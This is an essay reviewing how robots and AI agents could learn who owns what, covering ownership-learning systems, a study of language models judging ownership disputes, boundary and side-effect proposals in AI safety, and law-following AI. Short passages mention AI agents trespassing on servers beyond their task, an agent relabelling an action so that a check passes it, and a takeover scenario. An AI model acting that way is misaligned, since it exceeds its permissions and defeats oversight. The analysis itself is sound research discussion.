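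Tan and colleagues point out that someone who stops a robot with "Don't, that's Casey's!" is telling it that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick the mug up, and that the second follows from the first. The robot has to be able to learn from any of these alone, since people often give only the order or only the reason.

Suppose a person tells the robot not to throw away a red block that belongs to Xuan. The learning algorithm begins with a norm that forbids throwing away anything. This is too broad, so the algorithm adds conditions, keeping a version that covers the red block and as few permitted objects as possible. With only one example, "if it is red" and "if somebody owns it" fit equally well. If the robot is then told that it may throw away a red block that nobody owns, the algorithm looks for the part of the norm that covers the new block and as few forbidden objects as possible,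 and removes it. As in the puzzle of the lawn, but with colour in place of grass, the robot needs examples in which red objects are unowned or owned objects are not red.

People can also state a norm outright, and the algorithm may then narrow it to fit earlier examples but never widens it. Tan and colleagues reason that "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "not while I'm using it", but almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

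To guess who owns an unclaimed object, the robot compares it with objects that people have claimed, using their position, their colour and the last time each person handled them. When someone forbids an act that the robot thought was fine, either the object has an owner the robot didn't know about or there is a norm it hasn't learned. Tan and colleagues found no principled way to decide between these explanations, so they used a rule of thumb. If the current norms conflict with more than 10 per cent of people's instructions, the robot looks for new norms. Otherwise it keeps the norms and revises its view of who owns the object.

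They tested the parts of the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The norms the system had to learn forbade throwing away anyone's blocks, picking up the second person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The table shows the share of permissions that the learned norms predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

| Share of permissions the robot heard | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
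|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that allowed everything would have scored 58.3 per cent. When ownership was uncertain or there were few examples, the learned norms often meant something quite different from the real ones, even though they predicted most permissions correctly. So a robot can seem to respect property while following a rule about colour or position. Tan and colleagues say people can correct the robot by stating the real norm, which works if they notice the mistake.

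In a separate test, the robot was told the owners and permissions for half the blocks and guessed the owners of the rest with about 90 per cent accuracy. The simulation made this easier by placing each person's blocks close together and having owners touch their blocks a hundred times as often as other people did.

In the last simulated test, which was closer to a real job, the robot had to throw away every block unless a norm forbade it, and it learned only from correction. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When the job was to collect the blocks, it again averaged 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75.

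These are good results after only 20 examples, but the robot learns partly by doing the wrong thing and having someone stop it. When nobody objected, it recorded its own guess as correct. That was sound in the simulation because the instructor corrected every mistake. But if Ben were away, nobody would object when Ana's robot took his ladder, and the robot would record that the ladder was free to use.

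In a video demonstration on Baxter, a user stops the robot with "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot correctly guesses that the other red objects are hers too and leaves them alone. When a second user asks it to throw one of them away, it refuses and apologises. He then claims that the object is his alone, and the robot throws it away. The robot uses testimony, as children do, but it doesn't consider whether the speaker has a reason to lie. The system also can't represent borrowing or the higher-level rights and duties that Hohfeld described. Its norms cover only the robot's own acts.

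### One "no" about the ladder

Bayes' rule lets the robot work backwards from a prohibition to an owner. Suppose Ana's robot finds a ladder leaning on the fence between the two gardens and, from its position, puts the chance that it is Ben's at 30 per cent. The robot reaches for it and someone calls out "Don't take that!" The new probability is:

`P(Ben's | "don't") = P("don't" | Ben's) × P(Ben's) / P("don't")`

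If the robot's only relevant norm is "don't take Ben's things", then P("don't" | Ben's) is 1, since the norm applies if the ladder is his. Before anyone spoke, the norm was as likely to apply as the ladder was to be Ben's, so P("don't") is 0.3. The result is 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the robot is now certain that the ladder is Ben's.

That is far too confident, because the ladder might be broken. Suppose the robot also has a norm against using broken ladders and assigns a 20 per cent chance to this one being broken, independent of who owns it. Using the ladder is now permitted only if it is neither Ben's nor broken, so P("don't") is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. After a "don't", the chance that the ladder is Ben's becomes 0.3 / 0.44, or about 68 per cent. How much the robot should infer from one "don't" depends on how many other reasons for it the robot takes into account.

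The robot needs this figure to know whom to ask. It doesn't need it to leave the ladder alone, because it has already been told "don't". Tan and colleagues deliberately keep such inferences out of the data the robot uses to guess who owns other objects. If the robot used its guess about the ladder to decide who owned the paint tins next to it, and then used the tins to confirm that guess, it would grow more certain without gaining any new evidence.

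If nobody had called out, the right conclusion would depend on whether anyone was there. In an empty street, silence is equally likely whoever owns the ladder, so the chance that it is Ben's stays at 30 per cent.

### Learning by asking

A robot can ask people what belongs to them instead of reaching for things and waiting for complaints. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*, by Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, describes ActOwL, a system that chooses which questions to ask. The robot starts with a map of the objects and their colours, sizes and shapes. A language model (GPT-4) separates objects that people usually share, such as refrigerators, from those that usually belong to one person, such as bags, and the robot asks only about the second group. A statistical model combines people's answers with each object's position and appearance, on the assumption that a person's belongings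 tend to lie close together and look alike.

The robot next asks about the object with the highest information gain, the one for which an answer should most reduce its uncertainty. If a cup is equally likely to be Ana's or Ben's, the answer supplies one bit of information. If it is 95 per cent likely to be Ben's, the answer supplies only about 0.29 bits on average. An answer about one cup can also reduce the robot's uncertainty about the book beside it. The language model then words the question and identifies whom "mine" or "my father's" refers to.

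In a simulated home with three people and 12 objects, ActOwL learned faster than versions that chose questions at random or relied on the language model alone. With 20 objects, it did worse than a version without the language model. GPT-4 had classed boxes as shared, so the robot never asked about them and the mistake went uncorrected. In a real laboratory with seven people and 48 objects, many of the belongings looked alike, and choosing questions carefully worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. Hashimoto and colleagues also assumed that people always answer correctly, and their method could not represent an object that belongs to two people out of seven.

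Their next system, COIN, deals with joint ownership and is meant to distinguish borrowing from owning. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested it in a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects. The robot has a log of who did what with each object ("Bob takes the Marker") and a record of each person's role and occupation. A newer language model, GPT-4o, gives each person a score between 0 and 1 for each object.

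The language model's scores are not reliable probabilities, so COIN uses a technique called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. It first looks at objects whose owners it knows and finds a cut-off that a true owner's score reaches at least 80 per cent of the time. For a new object, everyone who reaches the cut-off remains a possible owner, and the robot asks if too much doubt remains. (The paper claims that the method keeps all the true owners of an object in the running with 80 per cent probability. But it sets the cut-off by each object's highest-scoring owner, so for joint property the guarantee covers only one of them.)

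COIN identified the exact set of owners for 98.8 per cent of the objects. For objects that people sometimes borrowed, it got 98.7 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent for a rule that the last user is the owner and 73.3 per cent for a rule that the most frequent user is. Most of this accuracy came from asking people questions. COIN asked 28.4 questions on average about 34 objects, and its accuracy fell to 57.4 per cent without them. When the researchers removed the log of who used what, accuracy stayed the same and the robot asked about four more questions. A family could tolerate that many questions for a week, but a street with 200 things would need about 167 at the same rate, and many of the people the robot needed to ask would be out.

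Some of COIN's mistakes resemble the habit that Boyer's critics described. It uses the known owners of nearby and similar objects as clues, and in one run it attributed the son's cup to his mother because its guesses about different objects had reinforced one another. It also relies on roles, so from the start it rated the father, an office worker, as very likely to own the laptop. He did own it in this simulation, but the robot would presumably start with the same estimate in a household where the laptop was the mother's.

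Other researchers rely more on watching. *An Interactive Learning Framework for Item Ownership Relationship in Service Robots* combines observation of what people carry with users' corrections. *COOL*, published in October 2026, describes a robot that explores an office to update its memory of who uses what, and infers owners without labels or conversation. This helped it find people's belongings, even when objects looked alike or had moved. The approach suits a robot that has to fetch "my cup", because a person who says this probably means the cup they usually use. It works less well for Ben's ladder, because if he lends it to Ana for the summer, the robot will see her use it every day and may never have heard them agree to the loan.

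### Forty-two disputes

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about who owns what, so perhaps they need less teaching. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 42 short disputes in which two to four parties each have some claim to a thing. They compared 108 participants in China with 24 language model configurations, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each participant divided 100 points among the parties according to how strongly the thing belonged to each, and each model did this five times. Both were told to answer from intuition rather than law.

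If one respondent divides the points 70 to 30 and another 50 to 50, 20 of the 100 points would have to move to make the answers match, so their similarity is 0.8. Averaged over all the disputes, the similarity was 0.698 between people and models, 0.700 among people, and 0.829 among models.

The models' score of 0.698 is weak evidence that they judge ownership as well as people do. A model that always gave the average human answer would agree with people at least as well as they agree with one another, because people are on average closer to the middle of the group than to each other. The models' answers varied only about a third as much as people's, so the score suggests that they cluster somewhere away from the average human answer. Xiao and colleagues did find differences between the two groups' average answers. The models also shared things out more evenly, averaging 0.788 compared with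 0.506 for people on a scale from 0, where one party gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

Three of the disputes concern someone who makes a new thing from another person's material. In the first, A gives B a bundle of wild grass, and B spends a long time weaving it into a rabbit. The typical answer gave the maker 90 points among people and 80 among models. When the material was iron and the product a sword, people split into a larger group that gave the maker about 70 points and a smaller group that gave about 14. The models' answer was also 70. When the material was gold and the product a necklace, the maker's average was 43 points lower than for grass among people, but only 21 points lower among models. The material's value seems to affect the models' answers less than people's, although the three stories differ in other ways too.

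People split into distinct camps in 14 of the 42 disputes. The models' answers didn't split in any of those, and in 11 of them the models agreed on a single view. In one dispute, over a tent that a separating couple had shared, some people gave all the points to the partner who bought it and others divided them about equally. The models gave the buyer 70 points, which falls between the two camps' answers.

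For a robot near someone else's ladder, the most worrying cases are those in which people agree with each other but models give different answers. In one case, A inherits a remote cottage. B thinks it is abandoned, moves in and repairs it for many years, and the neighbours come to see B as its owner. The typical human answer gave A 89 points, while the typical model answer gave A 45. In another case, a borrower sells a borrowed music box to an honest buyer, and models tended to give the original owner less than people did. Models don't always favour later holders more than people do. When a wave carried off a piece of amber before its discoverer could pick it up, and someone else found it, people typically gave the second finder everything, while models gave the discoverer a substantial share.

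A robot also can't act directly on a score of 45 points. The points measure how strong a claim is, so 45 doesn't mean a 45 per cent chance that A owns the cottage, and it doesn't determine who may give a visitor permission. If a robot divided the claim to Ben's ladder 70 to 30 between him and Ana because she had used it all summer, it would still have to work out whether her permission was enough.

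The study covers mostly everyday objects and participants from one country, so the typical human judgement may differ elsewhere. But people outside this sample disagree too. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, a 2024 paper by Xiuyuan Zhang, Paul Bloom and Julian Jara-Ettinger, found at least two intuitive theories of ownership, one based on intentions and the other on physical possession. Participants overestimated how much others agreed with them. A user who teaches a robot who owns what may therefore pass on one side of a dispute without knowing that there is another, which is a separate problem from deciding which side the robot should take.

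### Judging and acting

Xiao and colleagues asked models who owned things, but not what the models would do with them, and say that the link between these judgments and behaviour remains untested. Zhang and her co-authors found that people's views of who owned an object predicted whether they thought it acceptable for someone to use, alter or destroy it, even when nobody had mentioned ownership. People may still do things they consider unacceptable, so this finding does not show that their views of ownership guide their behaviour.

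The break-ins of 2026 are a reason to doubt that good judgment is enough, since many of the agents acknowledged that the servers were outside their task and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in this study, also took unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's tests, although its answers to the 42 disputes were slightly closer to the spread of human answers than the average model's. The two results come from quite different settings, so they don't measure a gap between the model's judgment and its behaviour, but they show that a model can do reasonably well on the questionnaire and still trespass.

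NormAct (2026), a related benchmark that Xiao and colleagues cite, tests whether embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, comply with unstated social norms. It covers social norms in general. A test for ownership would have to measure both what a model does and what it believes about who owns what, in the same situation. For example, researchers could give an agent a job that goes faster with a ladder belonging to a neighbour, Ben, record what it does, and ask it in a separate run whose ladder it is. Suppose the agent takes the ladder in 30 runs out of 100. If it says in nearly all the separate runs that the ladder is Ben's and that he hasn't lent it, most of those 30 are probably failures of conduct. If it often says that Ben threw the ladder away, ignorance could explain many of them. The researchers would also need runs in which Ben has given permission, because otherwise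 an agent that never touches any ladder would get a perfect score.

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Better cues and more questions would help an agent that is wrong about the owner, but not one that knows the owner and takes the ladder anyway. Tan and colleagues' robot avoids the second failure by checking its norms and permissions before every action and refusing those that are clearly enough forbidden. An agent built on a language model could run a similar check before each step. The check would still depend on how the agent described the step, and an agent trying to finish the roof might describe taking the ladder as tidying up.

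## Can protecting boundaries or avoiding side effects replace property?

A machine that has to learn who owns everything in a street will make mistakes, so some AI safety researchers have looked for rules that don't mention ownership. One proposed rule is that machines should respect the boundaries of living things. Another is that they should avoid changing the world more than their task requires. Researchers hope these rules would protect most of what matters to people without encoding any law. Ana's robot would leave Ben's ladder alone because taking it would cross a boundary or do lasting damage, without having to identify its owner.

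### The inside, the outside and the channels between them

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, introduced the idea of protecting boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022). His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Each separates a living system from its surroundings, and he thinks outsiders can detect it without relying on the system's own opinion, so he treats boundaries as more than social norms.

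Part of Critch's motivation comes from bargaining theory, where each side needs a fallback, the result it gets if talks fail. If Ben turns down Ana's offer for the ladder, he still has a ladder in his shed. But if she can empty the shed while they talk, his refusal is worth very little. Critch points out that a fallback is only useful if people have a protected place to walk away to, which for many is their home.

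A few months later, Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gave a mathematical definition. He divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- *V*, the viscera, is everything inside the system. For Ben, this means his organs and thoughts.
- *A*, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, such as his voice and hands.
- *P*, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mainly controls, such as what reaches his eyes and ears.
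- *E*, the environment, is everything else, including the robot.

A Markov blanket, a term from statistics, is a set of variables that separates two others. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. Critch calls his version "directed", because influence goes out through *A* and comes in through *P*, and "approximate", because real boundaries leak. He measures the inward leak, or infiltration, at each moment by

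`I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )`

and then combines the moments, for example by averaging them. Here *I* is mutual information. It gives the number of bits that the outside world would reveal about Ben's next state to someone who already knew his present state, including what he was perceiving. The outward leak, exfiltration, is the mirror image. A scanner that read Ben's thoughts without his saying anything would cause it.

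Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to shout good morning to Ben. The sound reaches his ears before it affects his thoughts, so the infiltration is zero. If the robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to inject a sedative into his blood with a needle he can't feel, you can tell from his next state how the coin landed, so the infiltration is one bit.

The measure depends on how likely each course of events is, so it can be zero or close to it even when the robot drugs Ben. If the robot drugs him with a probability of one in a thousand, the infiltration is about 0.011 bits. If it is certain to drug him, the infiltration is zero, because nothing outside his body is uncertain, so his body's state carries no information about it. A usable rule therefore has to compare what happens to Ben with what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

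Critch also requires that the inside and the boundary together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. This lets him distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled creatures open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens its membrane by following its own decision rule, so neither violates the other's boundary. He suspects that living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries, and that someone could prove a theorem about this, but he labels the idea speculation.

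### How few prohibitions would be enough?

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that people could list understandable features of possible futures such that a machine could feasibly keep all of them close to zero, and humanity would very probably survive if it did. He was optimistic largely because of the work on boundaries, whose violations could make up most of the list. If the hypothesis is true, a designer would not have to specify everything that people value before building a powerful machine.

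Davidad doesn't think boundaries would be enough by themselves. He answered a reader's list of hard cases in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), a post by Chris Lakin. He counts an act as piercing a person's boundary if it makes a simple model of that person predict worse than it otherwise would have. The model assumes that the outside affects the person only through the usual channels. Sealing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably counts, because the model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets. Withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't count, and destroying all of somebody's food sources almost surely doesn't either. He would therefore add a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water. He called advertising a weak point of the concept, because even ordinary advertising can be bad for people without breaking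 the model.

Protecting boundaries is also of limited use against harms that start inside them. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) includes an explanation of davidad's plan that contrasts cancer with pandemics. A machine that guards people's boundaries can act against a virus or a violent attacker, because both come from outside. Cancer grows inside the boundary, so the machine would have to cross the boundary to remove it.

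In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad says that an overzealous guardian could stop a surgeon from operating on a consenting patient unless the guardian had a "boundary protocol", a rule for how people open their boundaries to others. He thought a full theory of such protocols would be better than his own approach, but didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Bruns's rule about property also left no room for permission.

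How a machine combines violations also matters. In 2022 davidad sketched an AI "night watchman" whose utility would be the score of the worst-off citizen, counting both violated boundaries and a lack of basic resources. Including resources addresses the old complaint that property does nothing for people who have none. But suppose that losing the ladder gives Ben a score of −3, while someone across town is at −10. The lowest score is −10 whether or not Ben loses his ladder, so the watchman has no reason to protect it. It would even take the ladder from Ben if doing so raised the other person's score to −5. This watchman treats respect for boundaries as a goal to maximise, whereas Nozick would have made it a side constraint.

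### Penalties for lost options

According to the same compilation, Critch and his colleagues believed that many attempts to minimise side effects could be restated more precisely as respecting boundaries. Research on side effects had started with simpler accidents, such as the box-carrying robot breaking a vase. Designers can't list everything a robot might damage, so researchers looked for a general penalty on unnecessary change.

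In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, in which a robot loses points for every situation that is harder to reach from the present one than from a baseline. Breaking a vase makes every situation with the vase intact unreachable, whereas moving it incurs only a small penalty because the robot can move it back.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the robot compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one test environment, a robot like this would take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a person from eating it. Ana's robot would likewise try to stop Ben from sawing up his own ladder. The robot avoids this problem if it instead compares the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing, because Ben would have sawn up the ladder anyway.

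Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed a related method, attainable utility preservation, in 2019. The robot has a set of extra goals, which may be random, and checks how each action changes its ability to achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, it maximises

`R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |`

*R* is the reward for the task. *Qᵢ* is how well the robot could achieve extra goal *i* after taking action *a*, or after doing nothing. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses, so the robot also has a reason not to become more powerful than the task requires.

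Suppose Ana's robot has three extra goals: getting onto a roof, keeping a dog in the garden, and painting a fence. Borrowing Ben's ladder raises its ability to get onto a roof from 6 to 7 and changes nothing else, so the sum is 1. Removing Ana's fence, as she has asked, lowers its ability to keep a dog in from 8 to 1 and its ability to paint a fence from 5 to 0, so the sum is 12. If using the ladder is worth 25 units, removing the fence is worth 20, and λ is 2, the totals are

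`ladder: 25 − 2 × 1 = 23     fence: 20 − 2 × 12 = −4`

The robot takes the ladder without asking and refuses to remove the fence. If the designer lowers λ to 1, removing the fence is worth 20 − 12 = 8, so the robot removes it. But it would then also remove a similar fence of Ben's if the benefit to Ana, minus the loss to Ben, came to 20. No value of λ makes the robot treat the two fences differently, because the formula doesn't depend on who owns them.

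These early methods worked in small grid worlds. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a much more complex game in which one careless move can set off changes that spread. Preserving the ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. The same year, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to do possible future tasks.

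Later work paid more attention to whose options a robot preserves. In 2022, Parand Alamdari and colleagues proposed that an agent should consider how its actions affect what others can do afterwards. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham went further in 2025, suggesting that machines should actively increase people's power to achieve a wide range of goals, with extra weight on people who have little power.

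Including Ben's options helps, because the robot would leave the ladder if he were about to clear his gutters. But if he is unlikely to come home early and need the ladder, the expected loss is small and the robot still takes it, as it did when it counted his annoyance at finding out.

### Four cases

Neither proposal gives the same answers as property law in ordinary cases.

| Case | Property | Boundaries | Side effects |
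|---|---|---|---|
| The robot borrows Ben's ladder while he is away | Needs his licence | A violation if it enters his yard | Almost no penalty |
| It moves Ben's money to Ana's account | Theft | Depends on what counts as Ben's boundary | Little penalty if it can move the money back |
| It puts too many of Ana's sheep on a shared field | Breaks the village's rules | No clear violation | A penalty if its own sheep ruin the grass |
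| It removes Ana's fence at her request | Allowed | Allowed if the rule recognises her consent | A large penalty |

Taking the ladder while Ben is away changes nothing in his body, so protecting only the boundary of his skin gives the robot no reason to leave the ladder alone. Treating the fence around his yard as the boundary works better. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) counts stealing an object from someone's house as a violation, though a less serious one than burning the house down, which destroys the boundary itself. One reader added that constant theft might also amount to destroying the boundary if the victim could never build up any possessions.

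But the boundary in these examples is around the house, so it protects the ladder only while the ladder is there. If Ben lends the ladder to a neighbour, taking it crosses the neighbour's boundary, not Ben's. If a thief puts it in his own shed, the rule protects the shed against Ben when he comes to get it back. Title depends on the ladder's history, so boundaries that follow possession can't establish who owns it.

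Moving objects also raise a technical problem for Markov blankets. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* describes a model whose variables represent small regions of space and time. If a grasshopper might hop in either of two directions, no fixed set of regions surrounds it in both cases. The same problem arises if Ben's ladder might be in his shed or on Ana's roof. Defenders reply that the blanket could consist of more abstract variables, such as "the surface of the ladder, wherever it is". That seems possible, but the designer then has to decide which objects need such variables and connect each object to a person.

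Even with land, legal protection is weaker near the boundary than further inside. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes an argument by Shoked and Dana that the law protects the core of private property intensely and its edges much less. They look at trespass, aircraft and police searches. A robot that treated every fence as an equally strong barrier would be stricter than the law.

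A bank balance has no physical surface. Critch suggests that the boundaries between accounts could also be Markov blankets, and that moving one company's money to another without permission from the relevant people would violate them. Computer security already protects accounts in a similar way. In the object-capability model, which the compilation connects with boundaries, each program can read or change only what it has permission to use, and cryptography can enforce this. This works well against intruders who don't have a password, but if the robot has found Ben's, its instruction to the bank looks exactly like his. To detect the problem, a machine needs information about who may give permission, which a title record is meant to provide.

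The side-effect penalty doesn't reliably stop the transfer either, because a robot that can send the money back has lost hardly any options. Attainable utility preservation does better if the robot can spend from Ana's account, because it penalises the power the robot has gained. But the robot would have gained exactly as much power if Ben had paid Ana for a month's work. Penalising gains in power does have an advantage over property, because a robot that lawfully bought every ladder in the street would violate nobody's title but would still be penalised for the control it gained.

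Suppose that 50 households may each graze four sheep in the shared field, and that the grass survives up to 250. Ana's robot puts out ten. It crosses nobody's skin or fence, because her household may use the field. A boundary around the whole village keeps strangers' sheep out but doesn't divide the grass among the villagers. Side-effect penalties can also fail to protect the grass, although they seem better suited to this case because bare ground closes off many options. If all 50 households have such robots, there are 500 sheep. Each robot compares this with the outcome if it held back its own six extra sheep. The field would still have 494 and the grass would still die, so each robot's penalty is small. Under a rule of four sheep per household, every extra sheep is a violation.

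Protecting boundaries should work best for Ana's fence, since she is opening her own boundary, as Alex and Bailey do. Critch describes a similar arrangement with an electrician, who may enter a customer's home and change the wiring for the agreed repairs, but may not send emails from the customer's account. He calls this working within a scope, which closely resembles a licence for a particular purpose. But Ana's fence also encloses one side of Ben's garden. If she alone owns it, the law may well let her remove it, yet a machine that guarded Ben's boundary would have a reason to stop her.

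### Stretching the boundary

Defenders can extend the idea to cover more of what people own. In his post on membranes, Lakin writes that it may be possible to formalise the boundaries of physical property. When the reader asked about destroyed food sources, he replied that boundaries might cover them if they extended as far as property rights. Somebody else then pointed out that most people's food belongs to a farmer. If Ben's boundary includes everything he depends on, it overlaps with the farmer's, the shop's and those of most of his neighbours. People would cross one another's boundaries all day, and only their implied consent would make this acceptable. As another reader argued, the boundary would then make no difference, because everything would depend on who had consented to what.

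A comment on the exchange with davidad accepts part of this. It suggests that boundaries around property or towns are partly a matter of choice, since they vary with culture and local law. A designer could adopt the boundaries that the law already protects, which would also make the system easier to introduce. That plan is sensible, but someone would still have to encode property law in the machine.

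The defenders can best reply that they never promised to replace all of property. Lakin describes his proposal as bare minimum safety, and davidad mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe. For that, it may not matter much whether a machine borrows ladders, as long as it doesn't kill or drug people. Bodies have fairly clear insides and outsides, and nearly everybody objects when someone violates theirs. Side-effect penalties also guard against accidents that property rules don't cover. Boundary protection and side-effect penalties could therefore both be useful alongside a title record, and would still give some protection if the record was wrong.

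Critics doubt that boundaries are enough even to prevent catastrophe. One reader of the compilation imagined an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die, although the AI hasn't crossed anyone's boundary. Lakin answered that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. But then whether the AI has committed a violation depends on what it promised in the past, much as ownership depends on past transfers.

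Philosophers will find much of this familiar. D'Alessandro has encouraged people who work on boundaries to read the libertarian literature so that they don't reinvent it, and davidad has acknowledged that his "night watchman" comes from Nozick. D'Alessandro also recommends the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a slave is unfree even if a kind master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a robot strong enough to empty every shed in the street crosses no boundary if it leaves them alone, but Ben keeps his ladder only because the robot chooses not to take it.

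Nozick described each person's rights as a line around an area of "moral space", and spent much of a chapter on whether others may cross that line without consent if they pay compensation. We can't answer that question by measuring infiltration in bits, because an injection of medicine and one of poison can cause the same infiltration.

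## Which property rules should a machine follow when people disagree?

A rule against using or selling someone's property without consent works only if people agree on who has which rights to it. Suppose Ben made a hammer and lent it to Ana nine years ago, and the law where they live ends a lender's claim after six years. Legally, the hammer is now Ana's. Ben says it is still his, because he made it and never gave it away. Their neighbours have a custom that the borrower in an old loan may keep using the thing but must return it when the lender wants it back. If Ana asks her robot to sell the hammer, the law allows the sale, but Ben's principle and the custom both forbid it. If she asks the robot to knock in a nail with the hammer, only Ben's principle forbids it.

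Surveys have found that people disagree about ownership even in simple cases, so conflicts over it will be common. Someone has to decide whose rules determine who the robot records as the owner.

### The law, moral rights and local custom

The most developed proposal is that machines should follow the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They would place legal duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes as the proposal's central innovation. Earlier scholars mostly expected programmers to translate statutes into code, but O'Keefe and his colleagues think language models can increasingly read the law as it stands, keep track of changes and consult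 a lawyer in hard cases.

Their main argument is that the law is a more legitimate source of limits on an agent than its developers' ethics. Somebody has to limit what an agent will do for its user, and if developers rely on their own ethics, a very small group decides for everyone. Legislatures pass statutes by vote, and courts can strike them down. Courts can also give a binding answer when people disagree about what a law means, but no such body settles disagreements about ethics. Ana and Ben could both accept a judge's ruling on the hammer without agreeing about anything else.

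John Nay, a researcher in law and AI, makes a related case that treats the law as a source of information about what people want and doesn't depend on enforcing it against machines. Contract law shows how to read instructions that leave things out, and public law shows which harms a society has decided to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues quote his view that law is the most democratic expression available of people's values, but Nay also says it reflects who has held political power.

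Even supporters of law-following AI don't want machines to obey every law. O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* covers only a defined set of laws, and the later article says it is far more important for an agent to obey laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. One reader of the post replied that a machine guided by human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway.

Unclear law is harder to follow. An agent that relied on its own interpretation might reach wildly unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but the prediction must exclude its chances of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. Some questions also never reach a court, because people are unlikely to sue over something as minor as a hammer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects ideas from more than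 forty scholars and doesn't try to state a consensus.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic account of property rights that don't depend on law. Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour. They come to own an unowned thing by working on it, as long as they leave enough for others and let nothing spoil. He thought governments exist to protect such rights, so a government that takes them away does wrong even if it passes a law first. Locke's followers can fairly object that a machine with no standard except the law would rob people if the legislature told it to.

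People who accept Locke's principle still disagree about what it implies. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. A machine confident of its own answers could overturn a great many property titles at once. Those titles came out of earlier bargains and quarrels, and people would probably fight to keep them. Leaving unjust titles alone also has victims, but the victims of a machine's mistaken theory would have nobody to appeal to.

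The remaining option is to follow the norms of the people affected, who have to live with the result and often know things that aren't in any statute. These norms can be quite exact. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described a 1517 rule from the Swiss village of Törbel that let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, a limit their neighbours could check. Where a community is divided, a machine following this standard would record both views instead of averaging them. If half the street thinks Ben still owns the hammer and half thinks Ana does, averaging would give each of them a 50 per cent share, which nobody on the street believes is correct.

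### Slaves, stolen land, a village field and a border

The law fails worst where it has treated people as property. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 commanded citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and threatened anyone who hid them with prison and a fine of up to $1,000. A machine that obeyed it would have helped catch them. Locke's principle that people own themselves rightly implies that the machine should refuse, although Locke held shares in a slave-trading company and contributed to a constitution for Carolina that gave masters absolute power over their slaves. Local norms support refusal only if the enslaved count among the people affected, which the masters' customs denied.

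O'Keefe and his co-authors have some room to deal with unjust laws, because they leave open which laws an agent should follow and accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. But a designer who leaves out unjust laws is making a moral judgement, which following the law was supposed to avoid.

This judgement, at least, is short enough to write down, and the earlier eFLINT sketch needs it. In that code, persons and things are both just names, so a programmer could add `+thing(Ben)` and `+owner(Ana, Ben)`. Ben would then need Ana's licence to use his own body. A check that rejects any entry listing a person as a thing is easy to add, and it has to take priority over every law the machine receives.

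Ownership of land with an unjust past is less clear-cut. Suppose Ana's family honestly bought a field from people whose ancestors had driven out its first inhabitants. The register lists the field as hers. Her title is bad under a moral theory based on history, but Nozick's principle of rectification doesn't specify who should get what after five generations. Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that changed circumstances can sometimes supersede an old injustice, since a holding that was fair when few people needed the land may not be fair now. The descendants of both groups will probably disagree about whether that has happened here.

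Property law can also change. In the 1992 *Mabo* case, the High Court of Australia rejected the doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody when the British arrived. It recognised titles based on the customs of the original inhabitants, except where the government had validly extinguished them, for example by granting the land outright to someone else. A machine following Australian law would have had to revise its title records after the ruling. Before the ruling, it would not have helped the claimants, because it would have treated the doctrine they were challenging as settled.

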